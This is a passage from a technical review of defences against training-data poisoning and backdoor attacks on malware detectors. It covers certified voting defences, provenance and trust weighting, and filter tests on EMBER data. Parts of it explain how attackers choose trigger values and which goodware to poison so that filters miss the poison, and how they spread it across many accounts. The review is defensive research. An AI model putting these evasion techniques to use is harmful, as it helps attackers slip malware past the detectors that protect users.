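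These certificates apply to a file that stays the same, such as malware that an attacker added to the training set with a benign label. Even for such files, they cover only small amounts of poisoning. Košťál and Jureček's mislabelled malware made up 0.5% of the training data, more than twice the share at which bagging could no longer certify anything.

### Why a trigger needs more than a vote

In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes the malware as well as the training set. DPA's certificate for a triggered file means that the vote would have been the same without the poison, but the vote could still have been different without the trigger. On EMBER, the trigger often makes malware look harmless even to a clean detector.

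How much this matters depends on the attack. A clean detector still catches nearly all malware carrying the Jigsaw Puzzle trigger, so a plain vote might prevent most of that attack's effect. This assumes that models trained on 500 apps would be equally hard to fool, which nobody seems to have checked. For a general guarantee, the defender also has to prove that the trigger can't change the verdict.

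#### Random feature flips

BagFlip gets this proof by adding noise. It draws random bags as before, but also flips each feature of every training file and of the file under test with a small probability. An attacker who has changed one feature then can't be sure that the change will reach any model.

A simplified example shows how the proof works. Suppose the noise flips 5% of the features, there is no poison, and the trigger changes one feature of a malicious file from 0 to 1. After the noise, that feature is 0 in 95% of the copies of the original file but in only 5% of the copies of the triggered file. Suppose also that 98% of the models call the original file malicious. The defender has to assume the least favourable case, in which these votes come from every copy with a 0 and only three-fifths of the copies with a 1. For the triggered file, the malicious votes would then come from the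 5% of copies with a 0 and three-fifths of the 95% with a 1, a total of 62%, which is still a majority. If only 97% of the models had called the original file malicious, the same calculation would give 43%, and there would be no certificate.

With 5% noise, more than 97% of the models must agree before the defender can rule out even a one-feature trigger, and poison in the training set raises that threshold. With 20% noise, 88% agreement would be enough. But EMBER vectors don't tolerate much noise, and even 5% flips about 118 of the 2,351 features in every file.

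The table shows certified accuracy on EMBER when the attacker may change one feature in each poisoned training file but leaves the malware unchanged. The smaller bags hold 280 files instead of 300.

| Share of training files altered | 0 | 0.07% | 0.13% | 0.20% | 0.27% | 0.33% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | 82.7% | 75.1% | 66.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bagging, smaller bags | 79.1% | 75.3% | 70.2% | 14.7% | 0 | 0 |
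| BagFlip, 5% noise | 79.2% | 75.9% | 69.3% | 57.4% | 0 | 0 |
| BagFlip, 10% noise | 78.2% | 69.4% | 62.1% | 41.2% | 13.9% | 1.7% |

The noise extends the certificate from about 800 files to between 1,200 and 2,000. Zhang and colleagues report that on EMBER, the method could certify against almost no poisoned files when the attack was a real backdoor, where the attacker adds the same kind of change to the malware. It did provide certificates against one-feature triggers on Contagio, the PDF collection, which has only 135 features and 6,000 training files.

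BagFlip isn't especially slow by the standards of certified defences. On handwritten digits, training 1,000 models took about 16 hours on one graphics processor, and preparing a table of certificates took another two hours.

#### Evasion certificates for each model

PECAN, which the same team published a year later, keeps DPA's fixed parts and adds a check on each model. The check uses CROWN-IBP, an existing technique for neural networks that computes limits on a model's output for all changes to a given number of features. If the model would still classify the file as malicious after every such change, PECAN certifies its vote. Otherwise the model abstains. The limits are loose, so a model may abstain even when no trigger could fool it. PECAN tightens them by also training the models with CROWN-IBP, shifting gradually from ordinary loss to worst-case loss.

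The final verdict is still the majority of all the votes, but the certificate counts every abstention as a vote that the attacker controls:

r = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − 1) / 2⌋,

where N₁ is the number of certified votes for "malicious", N₂ the number for "benign" and N₃ the number of abstentions. If 2,600 of 3,000 models cast certified votes for "malicious", 100 for "benign" and 300 abstain, the verdict withstands any trigger of the chosen size together with 1,099 inserted files. If the number under the brackets is negative, PECAN has no certificate for the file at all.

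### PECAN against a real attack

Zhang and colleagues tested PECAN on the explanation-guided backdoor from the 2020 study. They altered 600 of EMBER's 600,000 training files and split the training set into 3,000 parts, so each model learned from about 200 files. CROWN-IBP used alone protects one ordinary model against triggers but not against poison. The other defences that issue certificates gave a verdict only if the certificate covered the full amount of poison. The table shows the results for a trigger of three features.

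| Defence | Triggered malware missed | Triggered malware caught | No verdict | Ordinary files correct | No verdict on ordinary files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 32.8% | – | 98.4% | – |
| Isolation forest | 28.7% | 71.3% | – | 94.2% | – |
| CROWN-IBP alone | 6.6% | 28.9% | 64.5% | 62.0% | 32.3% |
| DPA | 33.9% | 41.9% | 24.2% | 79.1% | 5.2% |
| PECAN | 2.2% | 29.5% | 68.4% | 42.4% | 56.4% |
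| PECAN, always answering | 25.5% | 74.5% | – | 89.2% | – |

The paper calls the first column of results the attack success rate, but the three figures for triggered malware add up to 100%, so the column seems to include malware that a defence would miss even without the trigger.

Against a three-feature trigger, PECAN missed very little triggered malware, mainly because it gave certified verdicts on fewer than a third of the triggered files. It gave them on fewer than half of the ordinary files. PECAN gave many more verdicts when the trigger was a single feature. It caught 49.4% of that triggered malware, missed 3.8% and gave no verdict on the rest, and it was right on 72.6% of ordinary files. Both triggers are small. The attacker in the 2020 study could control up to 17 features, and these certificates don't apply to a trigger of that size.

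DPA's results confirm that the trigger can help malware evade detection even without poisoned training data. Every DPA verdict was certified against the poison used, so the same vote among models trained on clean data would also have missed any triggered malware that DPA missed.

When PECAN had to classify every file, even without a certificate, it missed about as much triggered malware as a detector trained after filtering with an isolation forest, and it made nearly twice as many mistakes on ordinary files. Its advantage over that filter therefore comes almost entirely from leaving some files unclassified. The isolation forest's results also vary a lot between runs, with a standard error of nearly nine percentage points on triggered malware.

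The system abstained in some cases because the test was strict. Altering 600 files counts as 1,200 changes, so a malicious verdict needed certified votes from at least 2,701 of the 3,000 models, or 90%. If an attacker could only add 600 new files, 2,101 votes would be enough. A vendor that worries mainly about attackers uploading new files could therefore certify more verdicts with the same models.

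Training takes too little time to be the main obstacle. On one graphics processor, training 200 models for EMBER took 1.3 hours, and training 400 models with half as many passes through the data took 0.6 hours. At that rate, the 300 passes used for the 3,000 models would take roughly four hours, plus the overhead of starting each model. Once the models have voted, each certificate takes one subtraction to compute.

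Feature partition aggregation, another certified method, did better in the same test by dividing the features instead of the files. Each model sees every training file but only some of the features, so a three-feature trigger can reach at most three models. The method missed 0.7% of triggered malware, caught 34.3%, and was right on 76.4% of ordinary files. However, its guarantee assumes that the attacker modifies existing files and changes the same features in each one. It doesn't cover new uploads, which are how an attacker would normally get poison into a malware training set. In a test with three different triggers at once, it caught only 13.1% of triggered malware, while PECAN caught 36.7%.

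### Certified detection of poisoned samples

More recently, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, applied certificates to filtering, with a detector for training sets in which some classes are much larger than others. They found that this imbalance makes most existing filters less reliable. It also makes backdoors easier to plant if the attacker relabels samples from small classes as the largest one. This matters for Android data, where goodware far outnumbers malware.

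RPP first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data. It then adds random noise to each sample several times and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A strong trigger keeps the prediction stable, so a very small change is suspicious. The defender sets the cut-off using about 100 clean samples. If 5% of these fall below the cut-off, the theory limits false detections to about 6% of the clean training samples.

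RPP's certificate guarantees that it will detect a poisoned sample if the trigger is large enough compared with the noise. Unlike the certificates of DPA and PECAN, it doesn't limit the effect of poisoned samples that go undetected. On CIFAR-10, with the largest class 100 times the size of the smallest, RPP found 52% to 100% of the poison across ten attacks. For two clean-label attacks, Sleeper Agent and Narcissus, it found 59% and 67%. False detections reached 25% in those tests and about 31% on another image set, well above the theoretical limit. This may be because the preliminary model has learned the samples being inspected, so its predictions for them are more stable than for the clean samples used to set the cut-off.

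Lin and colleagues tested RPP on images, not malware. The same noise would be hard to apply to an EMBER vector, whose features have very different scales, or to an Android vector of yes/no entries. RPP also conflicts with nested training, because it flags files whose verdicts are unusually stable under noise, while nested training flags files whose verdicts are unusually unstable. The two methods can't both be right about the same poisoned goodware under the same kind of noise, and only an experiment on malware could settle the question.

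### False alarms and abstentions

Vendors' obvious objection is that voting could raise too many false alarms. Detectors trained in the usual way on unpoisoned EMBER data wrongly flag about 1% of goodware or less, while DPA misclassified 15.7% of ordinary EMBER files in the PECAN experiments. If those errors were spread evenly between malware and goodware, DPA would raise nearly 16,000 false alarms per 100,000 goodware files.

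More votes wouldn't fix this, because the models make the same mistakes. DPA gave a verdict only when at least 90% of its 3,000 models agreed, so for nearly one ordinary file in six, at least that share made the same mistake. Requiring more than a simple majority to flag a file would barely reduce these mistakes, and it would let an attacker overturn a malicious verdict with fewer poisoned files.

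The best reply is that an abstention isn't a false alarm. PECAN was wrong on only 1.1% of ordinary files, compared with 1.6% for the undefended detector. Half of the EMBER test files are harmless, so even if every mistake were a false alarm, PECAN's false positive rate would be at most 2.3%. The same calculation gives at most 0.4% for feature partition aggregation. These rates are too high for some products but within the range that researchers treat as usable. A vendor could run the certified vote alongside its normal detector, trust the vote where it has a certificate, and use another method for the remaining files.

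The vendor would still need another way to classify the 56% of ordinary files on which PECAN gave no verdict, which are too many for human analysts to check. If the vendor falls back on the undefended detector, the backdoor is still there. Assuming that the two systems fail independently, about 48% of triggered malware would get through, compared with 67% for the undefended detector alone. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker could also try to cause abstentions, so that more files reach the weaker detector.

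The PECAN paper suggests combining its method with filters, because filters tend to miss small amounts of poison and certificates work only against small amounts. A filter may more easily catch an attacker who has to add thousands of files to get past the vote. With the training data split into 3,000 parts, though, no certificate on EMBER can cover 1,500 inserted files, or 0.25% of the training set, so the filter would have to work reliably against attacks of that size or larger.

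## The case for trusting sources instead of judging samples

The defences described so far examine a file's features or the model trained on them, and an attacker can adapt to both. A well-made poisoned file is a harmless program with a correct label and ordinary features, so the file itself may hold no evidence of an attack. Supporters of provenance instead look at who sent the file, when, and what else came with it. An attacker who needs thousands of poisoned files will find it hard to get them all into the collection without leaving a pattern.

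One real incident was discovered partly in this way. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes it in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples of it to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar, because a code-rewriting tool had been used to turn one original into many variants. According to an early text of the entry, preserved in Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, most of the variants wouldn't run, but several antivirus vendors still began to classify them as the ransomware.

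This attack was much cruder than a clean-label backdoor. The files were near-copies with a malicious label, and EMBER2024's near-duplicate removal would probably have dropped most of them. ATLAS lists the attacker as unknown and gives no figure for the harm to any detector.

### What a provenance record can hold

| Entry | What it can reveal | How an attacker can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Submitter's account | many odd files from one contributor | open more accounts |
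| Feed that delivered the file | a problem confined to one supplier | use several feeds |
| First-seen date | a burst of uploads | upload slowly |
| Signing certificate | which developer vouches for the program | leave the file unsigned, or steal a certificate |
| Prevalence on real machines | whether anyone uses the program | install it on machines the attacker controls |
| Labels, with dates | verdicts that changed after the first scan | nothing to do if the label is correct |

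Security companies already collect much of this information. Trend Micro's *Real-Time Detection of Malware Downloads via Large-Scale URL-File-Machine Graph Mining* describes a system that links files to the machines and web addresses involved in each download and records whether each file has a valid signature. VirusTotal (2025) describes investigators who searched its collection by the submitter's country. Most of the defences below need a stable identifier for each contributor, so country is too broad.

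The record is only useful if an intruder can't secretly rewrite it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, recommends a signed, append-only ledger, where people can add entries but can't change old ones. Such ledgers usually rely on cryptographic hashes, short codes that change if the data changes at all. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If an intruder alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 501, so they would have to rewrite and re-sign every later entry to hide the change.

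The NSA also recommends that anyone who modifies a file sign the new version and store it as a separate entry. Before each training run, the defender checks the database's certificate and stops the run if the check fails. Signed records can also cover whole datasets. Under C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, the record for an unpacked dataset can name the compressed archive it came from.

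These measures protect files after they arrive. If an attacker uploads a poisoned program through an ordinary account, the record will be accurate and the signatures valid, but the defender still has to decide whether to trust the account.

### Testing a whole source at once

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed what they believed was the first filter based on provenance. It resembles RONI, but tests all the data from one source together:

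1. Choose an entry in the provenance record, such as the device or account, and group the untrusted samples by it.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted data and another without the first group.
3. Compare the two models on a trusted set. If the model without the group does better, remove the group for good.
4. Repeat for every other group.

A group has a larger effect on the model than a single sample, so its effect is easier to measure. Testing groups also requires training far fewer models. At three hours per model, testing 1,000 sources would take about 125 days on one laptop, while RONI would need two centuries to test 600,000 files.

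A second version needs no trusted set. It splits each group's data evenly between a training set and an evaluation set, and leaves a group out of the evaluation set while testing that group, so that a poisoned source can't influence its own test. Baracaldo and colleagues showed this problem in a small simulation where poison had moved a model's decision boundary from about 0 to 2.84. Removing the poison from the training data moved the boundary back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the evaluation data still contained poison. When the poisoned source was removed from both sets, accuracy rose to 93%.

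#### Results without malware

The main experiments tested only the version with a trusted set, and none of the data was malware. One dataset contained artificial points with two features, and the other contained handwritten fours and zeros. The researchers assigned the samples to imaginary devices, each entirely honest or entirely compromised. The table shows accuracy on the artificial data, with 50 samples per device. Guessing would give 50%.

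| Devices compromised | All poison removed | No defence | Provenance filter | Improved RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 50.6% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% |

The filter helped most against heavy poisoning. With only 10% of devices compromised, it did worse than no defence, probably because it removed honest devices. The filter drops a group if accuracy improves at all without it, and some improvements are due to chance. Malware attacks usually poison a much smaller share of the data than any in this table.

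The filter also needed a large trusted set. With 1,000 artificial training points, it did no better than no defence until it had 120 trusted points, and it came close to perfect detection at 280. For the digits, it needed about 150 trusted images for its best results, more than the 120 in the training set.

A more basic problem is that these attacks were meant to lower the model's overall accuracy, which a backdoor hardly affects. The filter is therefore weak against backdoors, as RONI is. Splitting the poison among 100 accounts weakens the filter further, because a model trained without one account still learns the backdoor from the other 99. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and left collusion to future work. No published experiment appears to report this kind of filter's poison recall on malware data.

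Grouping files by source might still help if the defender scored sources by something other than accuracy. Suppose a filter gives poisoned files suspicion scores that average only half a standard deviation above normal. That is too little to pick out a single file, but an average of 60 independent scores varies much less than one score. The average for an account with 60 poisoned files would be almost four standard errors above normal. In practice the gap would be less clear, because one honest developer's programs tend to resemble each other and may all score high together. An attacker could also halve the account's average excess by making half its uploads ordinary goodware.

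### Weighting sources by trust

A defender can trust a source to a degree instead of either keeping or dropping it. In the largest published example, *Polonium* (Chau, Nachenberg and colleagues, 2011) calculated a reputation for each file from the machines that had it. Customers of the antivirus company Symantec had volunteered the data, which covered 903 million files, 48 million machines and 37 billion links between files and the machines that reported them.

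Known goodware starts with a score of 0.99 and known malware with 0.01. An unknown file starts higher if it is on many machines. Each machine has its own reputation, which Symantec calculated with a private formula. An algorithm called belief propagation then raises the scores of files on reputable machines and lowers the scores of files on disreputable ones. Polonium recalculates the machines' reputations from the new file scores and repeats the process.

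Each link has a very small effect. If a machine is good with probability p, it multiplies the odds that its file is good by

(0.5 + 0.001(2p − 1)) / (0.5 − 0.001(2p − 1)).

For p = 0.9, that is about 1.003. A file with a starting score of 0.5 rises to only 0.502 if it is on three such machines, but to 0.96 if it is on 1,000.

Polonium caught 87.1% of malware among files found on at least four machines, with false alarms on 1% of goodware. For files on two or three machines, it caught 48%, which Chau and colleagues considered too low to be usable. In live use, it raised the detection rate of Symantec's existing methods by ten percentage points. *Guilt by Association* describes a later system, Aesop, which links files that often appear on the same machines. Aesop detected 99.6% of malware, with false alarms on 0.01% of goodware.

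These rates measure how well the system detects malware, not poison. A poisoned training file is harmless, so a high reputation would be correct. A reputation system could at most flag the file as too rare to judge, as Chau and colleagues suggest for files seen on fewer than about five machines.

#### Weighting the antivirus engines

Labels also come from sources of unequal quality. *Better Malware Ground Truth* (Kantchelian, Tschantz and colleagues, 2015) replaced rules such as "malicious if at least five antivirus engines flag it" with a weighted vote. Its model treats the true labels as hidden and uses expectation maximization, which alternates between estimating the labels from the engines' verdicts and estimating each engine's reliability from those labels.

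Suppose engine A flags 90% of malware and 1% of goodware, while engine B flags 60% and 20%. A flag from A multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by 90, and a flag from B by only 3. It would take flags from five engines like B to outweigh one from A, and even that assumes the engines make their mistakes independently, which some don't.

*Better Malware Ground Truth* reports that weighting engines' verdicts was consistently more accurate than every rule that counts flags, on 279,327 files from VirusTotal. Weighting should help against mislabelled malware, but it does nothing against a clean-label backdoor. Attackers may also be able to manipulate the verdicts, as Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trust under siege*.

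#### Weights in the training loss

To use trust in training, the vendor multiplies each file's loss by the weight of its source. The model then minimises

L = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on file i and wᵢ is the weight of the source that supplied it. Suppose 500,000 clean files come from established sources with a weight of 1. Another 100,000 clean files and 6,000 poisoned ones come from new sources with a weight of 0.1. The poisoned files are 1% of the training set by number, but they carry 600 of 510,600 units of weight, or about 0.12%.

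That may still be enough for a backdoor, since the attack that Zhang and colleagues tested on EMBER used only 0.1%. Weights also matter most where similar files have conflicting labels. If the training set contains hardly any malware with the trigger, few labels conflict with those of the poisoned files, and the model may learn the backdoor even if those files have little weight. An experiment could settle this fairly easily, but none seems to exist for malware.

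### Limiting what a new contributor can add

A large attack takes more work if the vendor limits how many files it accepts from each new contributor. If a vendor accepts at most 60 files from each new account, an attacker with 6,000 poisoned files needs 100 accounts. The vendor can raise the number of accounts needed by accepting a file only after several accounts have submitted it. The NSA recommends a similar rule for data collected from the web, such as trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites.

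| Attack | Poisoned files | Accounts needed | Accounts needed if three must submit each file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of 600,000 files | 6,000 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.1% of 600,000 files | 600 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.1% of 100,000 apps, as in Jigsaw Puzzle | 100 | 2 | 5 |

The cap does little against small attacks. It also has to apply across retraining rounds, or an attacker could add another 60 files per account each time. A patient attacker could submit ordinary goodware until an account no longer counts as new.

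Caps could make voting much more practical. If a vendor used Levine and Feizi's method but hashed the contributor's identifier instead of the file, all the files from one account would go to the same part, and 100 accounts could affect at most 100 models. A unanimous vote among 201 models would then certify a malicious verdict against 6,000 poisoned files. Each model would train on about 3,000 files, instead of the 50 it would get if the data were split by file. The certificate would still not cover the trigger's effect on the malware, and one very large feed would make the parts uneven. The guarantee follows from the original proof, but nobody appears to have tested this arrangement on malware.

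### Fake identities and compromised sources

Everything in the previous section depends on how hard it is to create a new account. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that an attacker can add data to a system trained on user data by creating an account. MITRE advises defenders who limit use of an AI service to watch for people who switch between accounts, and switching accounts would also get around a cap on uploads.

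Identity checks make an attack harder but don't always stop a determined person. In another ATLAS case, a man used stolen identities, forged licences and wigs to get past an automated identity check. He filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California, and dozens succeeded. An attacker limited to 60 files per account would need fewer than 180 identities, though the man used only several and had a strong financial motive.

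A compromised trusted source is a greater danger because it has full weight and no cap, so one breach could let in all 6,000 files. In December 2022, according to MITRE, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For five days, people who installed a pre-release version of PyTorch could receive the malicious package instead of the real one. The package stole information and did not poison training data, but the attacker exploited trust in PyTorch without breaking into the project.

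Datasets that consist of web addresses have a similar weakness. If a domain expires, someone else can buy it and replace the files. The NSA says that controlling enough data for effective poisoning often costs about $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60. It recommends that the curator publish a hash of each original file, so that users can discard any file that no longer matches. This would work for a fixed archive of goodware, but not for links to the latest version of a program, because the file is supposed to change with each update.

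Provenance is more clearly useful after a breach. If a vendor learns that intruders controlled a feed between two dates, it can find and remove every file that arrived through that feed in that period, then retrain. It doesn't need to know the trigger or decide which files are poisoned.

### Losing rare goodware

Small developers look much like attackers in a provenance record. Their accounts are new, their programs are on few machines, and many don't sign their files. In the Polonium data, about 850 million of the 903 million files had appeared on only one machine. A rule that excluded such files would keep out most poison uploaded by strangers, but it would also exclude about 94% of all the files in that data.

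That number overstates the loss of variety. Chau and colleagues believe that many of these single-machine files, or singletons, are common programs that changed slightly during installation, and that others are malware altered for each victim. But the rest would include custom software that only one firm uses, and a detector trained without such software may wrongly flag it as malware. None of the studies here measured how much a source filter raises the false positive rate for small developers.

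A classifier can judge rare files by their contents. *Large Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* reports one that found 92% of the remaining malicious singletons, with false alarms on 1.4% of benign ones. Such a classifier needs benign singletons in its training set, so a vendor can't avoid collecting them. The vendor could accept them at a low weight or ask developers to prove who they are, though most of the burden of proving identity would fall on the smallest developers.

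### Official recommendations

Government guidance treats provenance as one measure among several. The NSA tells organisations to use authoritative sources as far as possible and to consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material. Such a certificate can't cover poisoned samples that nobody has found. The same guidance recommends combining several models and running anomaly detection before training, and it calls filtering a "best-effort endeavor".

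In the July 2026 edition of ATLAS, MITRE recommends keeping a detailed history of each dataset, including its source and every modification, and a signed list of everything that went into building a model. It still advises developers to clean the data before training, and to repeat this for models that keep learning.

The NSA and its partners published further guidance in March 2026. CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* reports that it includes training data among the parts of the supply chain that can introduce vulnerabilities. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* adds that buyers should use the document to decide what to ask of vendors. A hospital buying a malware detector could ask which feeds the vendor trains on and whether it could remove one and retrain. The hospital would have no typical detection rate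 to compare with the vendor's own, because neither the 2025 guidance nor ATLAS gives one for provenance checks.

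## Do poisoned files stand out in malware features?

Some poisoned files stand out, and the attacker has a good deal of control over whether they do. Filters have removed every poisoned file from EMBER when the trigger used values that are rare in goodware, but almost none when it used values that many ordinary programs share. Triggers that use common values usually make a weaker backdoor, though recent results suggest that an attacker can recover much of the lost strength by choosing the right programs to poison.

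### Why image filters weaken

Tran and colleagues made their claim about spectral traces only for a neural network's learned representation. With boosted trees, the defender has to run the filter on the feature vector itself, where several things make it less effective.

One reason poisoned files are hard to spot is the number of features. If all 2,351 features in an EMBER vector were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two files would average 4,702, with a standard deviation of 137. When two files share a trigger of 17 features, those features add nothing to the distance, and the average drops by 34. That is a quarter of a standard deviation, so two poisoned files are hardly closer to each other than any other pair. If the defender keeps only 32 features, including all 17 in the trigger, the average for files that don't share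 the trigger is 64, with a standard deviation of 16. The same drop of 34 is then more than two standard deviations. Real features are neither independent nor normally distributed, but the calculation shows how much detection depends on guessing which features to keep.

Hashing makes this worse. The hashed entries, which make up nearly all of the EMBER vector, contain almost no information about the trigger and mostly add noise. Two unrelated names can also land in the same bin, making the files containing them look alike.

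Differences in scale between features are a separate problem. An EMBER vector can hold a timestamp above one billion next to a section count below 20. A spectral filter looks for the direction in which files vary most, and in raw data that direction is roughly the timestamp. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation fixes this but leaves the long tails, where a few harmless files have values far above the rest.

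Isolation forests fail on sparse Android vectors for a different reason. Each tree is built from a sample of 256 files, and a feature that appears in one app out of 1,000 is missing from about 77% of those samples. A tree can't split on a feature that has the same value in every file in its sample.

The labels also make poisoned files hard to spot, because "benign" covers drivers, games, installers and in-house payroll programs, while an image class usually contains one kind of thing. There are also only two classes, so a defender can't look for one that differs from the rest. Severi and colleagues gave this in 2024 as a reason why Neural Cleanse, a well-known image defence that searches for a suspicious target class, is hard to adapt to malware. Benign files also form dense groups, for example when thousands of programs come from the same compiler or installer kit, and a batch of poisoned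 files looks much like another such group.

A defender could train a neural network just for filtering, to get a learned representation. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough idea of how well that might work, using ordinary tables of data such as loan records and forest surveys. The study ran spectral signatures on the 64 values that enter the last layer of TabNet, a neural network for tables, and the poisoned rows mostly separated from the clean ones. When the trigger used the values most common in the target class, the filter mostly failed. On the forest data the poisoned rows were still visible, but one clean class showed a similar pattern, so the defender would not have known which to remove.

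The results were worse when the poisoned values varied from row to row. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) added the same shift to every poisoned row, so the final values differed between rows. Spectral signatures failed in more than 75% of cases, even though the filter was given the poisoning rate. In most cases, clean classes had the same score distribution as the poisoned class, so the filter would delete the same number of rows from each. These attacks used wrong labels, which should make them easier to detect than clean-label backdoors.

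But tabular features can't fully explain why the spectral filter fails, because it also missed nearly all the poisoned images in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, which used photographs. That paper attributed the failure to how close the poisoned images were to the clean ones in their class. This closeness may matter more than the type of data.

### The 2020 filter test

The most detailed test on malware is still the one from the original attack study. Severi and colleagues added 6,000 poisoned files to EMBER's training set, limited the trigger to the 17 editable features, and tried three ways of choosing its values:

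- MinPopulation takes the rarest value of each feature.
- CountAbsSHAP takes values that are fairly common but have little influence on the verdict.
- Combined picks values that real goodware has all at once.

All three filters ran on the files labelled benign, using only the 32 most important features. Spectral signatures removed the 15% of files with the highest scores. The HDBSCAN filter formed clusters of at least 3,000 files, then removed files with a probability that depended on their cluster's silhouette score. The isolation forest ran with its default settings.

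The first figure in each table cell is the share of the poison the filter removed, and the second is the share of the goodware it discarded.

| Detector | Trigger | HDBSCAN | Spectral signatures | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | MinPopulation | 64% / 34% | 16% / 15% | 100% / 3.7% |
| LightGBM | CountAbsSHAP | 56% / 31% | 16% / 15% | 100% / 3.8% |
| LightGBM | Combined | 27% / 38% | 5% / 15% | 3.4% / 3.0% |
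| Neural network | MinPopulation | 51% / 46% | 15% / 15% | 100% / 4.8% |
| Neural network | CountAbsSHAP | 42% / 42% | 15% / 15% | 100% / 5.1% |
| Neural network | Combined | 27% / 40% | 15% / 15% | 2.9% / 4.4% |

Deleting files at random would remove the same share of poisoned and clean files, so equal figures mean the filter did no better than chance. Spectral signatures did about as well as chance in five of the six runs and much worse in the other. In one of those five, against LightGBM and the MinPopulation trigger, they removed 962 poisoned files, while random deletion would have removed about 900. HDBSCAN did almost twice as well as chance in its best run, but against the Combined trigger it did worse than chance on both detectors.

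The isolation forest was 20 to 27 times better than chance against the first two triggers. With LightGBM and MinPopulation, it removed all 6,000 poisoned files, along with 11,184 goodware files. Against the Combined trigger, it caught 204 poisoned files.

The isolation forest may have discarded even fewer goodware files than that. The count of discarded goodware for spectral signatures is about 45,000 in every run, however many poisoned files the filter caught, which suggests that the count includes the poisoned files. If the isolation forest's count also includes them, it discarded 5,184 real goodware files in that run.

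The gap between the triggers comes from how many real programs share their values. If the attacker picks each value separately, no real program has the same combination once the trigger covers three or four features. The poisoned files then sit in an empty part of the feature space, where an isolation forest is good at finding them. A Combined trigger can cover as many as 32 features and still match hundreds or thousands of real programs, so its values don't set the poisoned files apart.

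Even the good results depended on which features the isolation forest used. When Severi and colleagues ran it on all the features instead of 32, the share of poisoned samples it caught in EMBER fell to about 1%. It caught none in the Drebin data and 12.5% in Contagio, whose PDF vectors are much shorter. That fits the arithmetic above, since a trigger makes up a larger part of a shorter vector.

Filtering with the isolation forest and retraining cut the attack success rate against LightGBM from 41% to 0.8% for MinPopulation and from 44% to 0.8% for CountAbsSHAP, but only from 17% to 16% for the Combined trigger. Even before filtering, the Combined attack succeeded less than half as often as the other two. The best argument for filters is that an attacker has to accept a much weaker attack to evade them.

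Some of the neural network's results are hard to explain by filtering. Spectral signatures removed about the same share of the Combined poison as random removal would, yet attack success fell from 15% to 3%. HDBSCAN removed half of the MinPopulation poison, but attack success rose from 59% to 65%. These results appear to come from single runs, and attack success can vary a fair amount between networks trained on similar data, so I would not give much weight to changes of this size.

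### Trigger values and the choice of programs

In 2026, Utomo and colleagues tested how far an attacker can move along this trade-off. They kept the trigger's features fixed, 17 on the 2018 edition of EMBER and 19 on the 64-bit Windows files of EMBER2024, and changed only their values. They trained a LightGBM detector on 120,000 files from the older dataset and 208,000 from the newer one, with a poisoning rate of 1%, and repeated each run three times. The isolation forest used 32 standardised features and removed 2% of the files.

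They also compared two ways of choosing which goodware to poison, at random or by similarity to malware. Each arrow in the table goes from the result for random choice to the result for malware-similar choice. Poison recall is for the malware-similar choice, and attack success is for a detector trained without filtering.

| Trigger values | Attack success, 2018 | Recall, 2018 | Attack success, 2024 | Recall, 2024 |
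|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest (MinPopulation) | 77.7% → 97.9% | 100% | 15.7% → 99.1% | 100% |
| Fairly common, little influence (CountAbsSHAP) | 69.7% → 98.9% | 99.7% | 15.4% → 99.0% | 100% |
| Benign-leaning | 74.8% → 88.7% | 98.6% | 17.4% → 93.4% | 99.0% |
| Benign-leaning, limited frequency | 60.7% → 95.4% | 90.3% | 15.5% → 95.8% | 78.9% |
| 95th percentile | 45.6% → 93.7% | 6.3% | 9.7% → 92.7% | 29.1% |
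| Little influence, found together in goodware | 28.8% → 79.3% | 1.1% | 11.4% → 98.9% | 10.3% |
| Benign-leaning, found together (Combined) | 46.9% → 86.9% | 0% | 7.2% → 72.3% | 2.6% |
| Typical of goodware | 5.8% → 42.7% | 0% | 2.7% → 67.2% | 0% |

With randomly chosen goodware, the older pattern holds, and the triggers that the isolation forest misses are clearly weaker than the ones it catches. On EMBER2024, the best attack under random choice let through only 17.4% of triggered malware. A vendor who looked only at those runs might conclude that newer data had mostly solved the problem.

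The results change when the attacker poisons goodware that resembles malware instead of choosing it at random. These programs lie close to the detector's decision boundary, so the model can't easily classify them by their other features and relies more on the trigger. On the 2018 data, the Combined trigger then reached 86.9% attack success with a recall of zero. On EMBER2024, one trigger reached 98.9% with a recall of 10.3%. Some of these averages have standard deviations of up to 20 percentage points over three runs, so the exact order of the stealthier triggers is uncertain, but the jump from random to malware-similar goodware on EMBER2024 is far too large to be noise.

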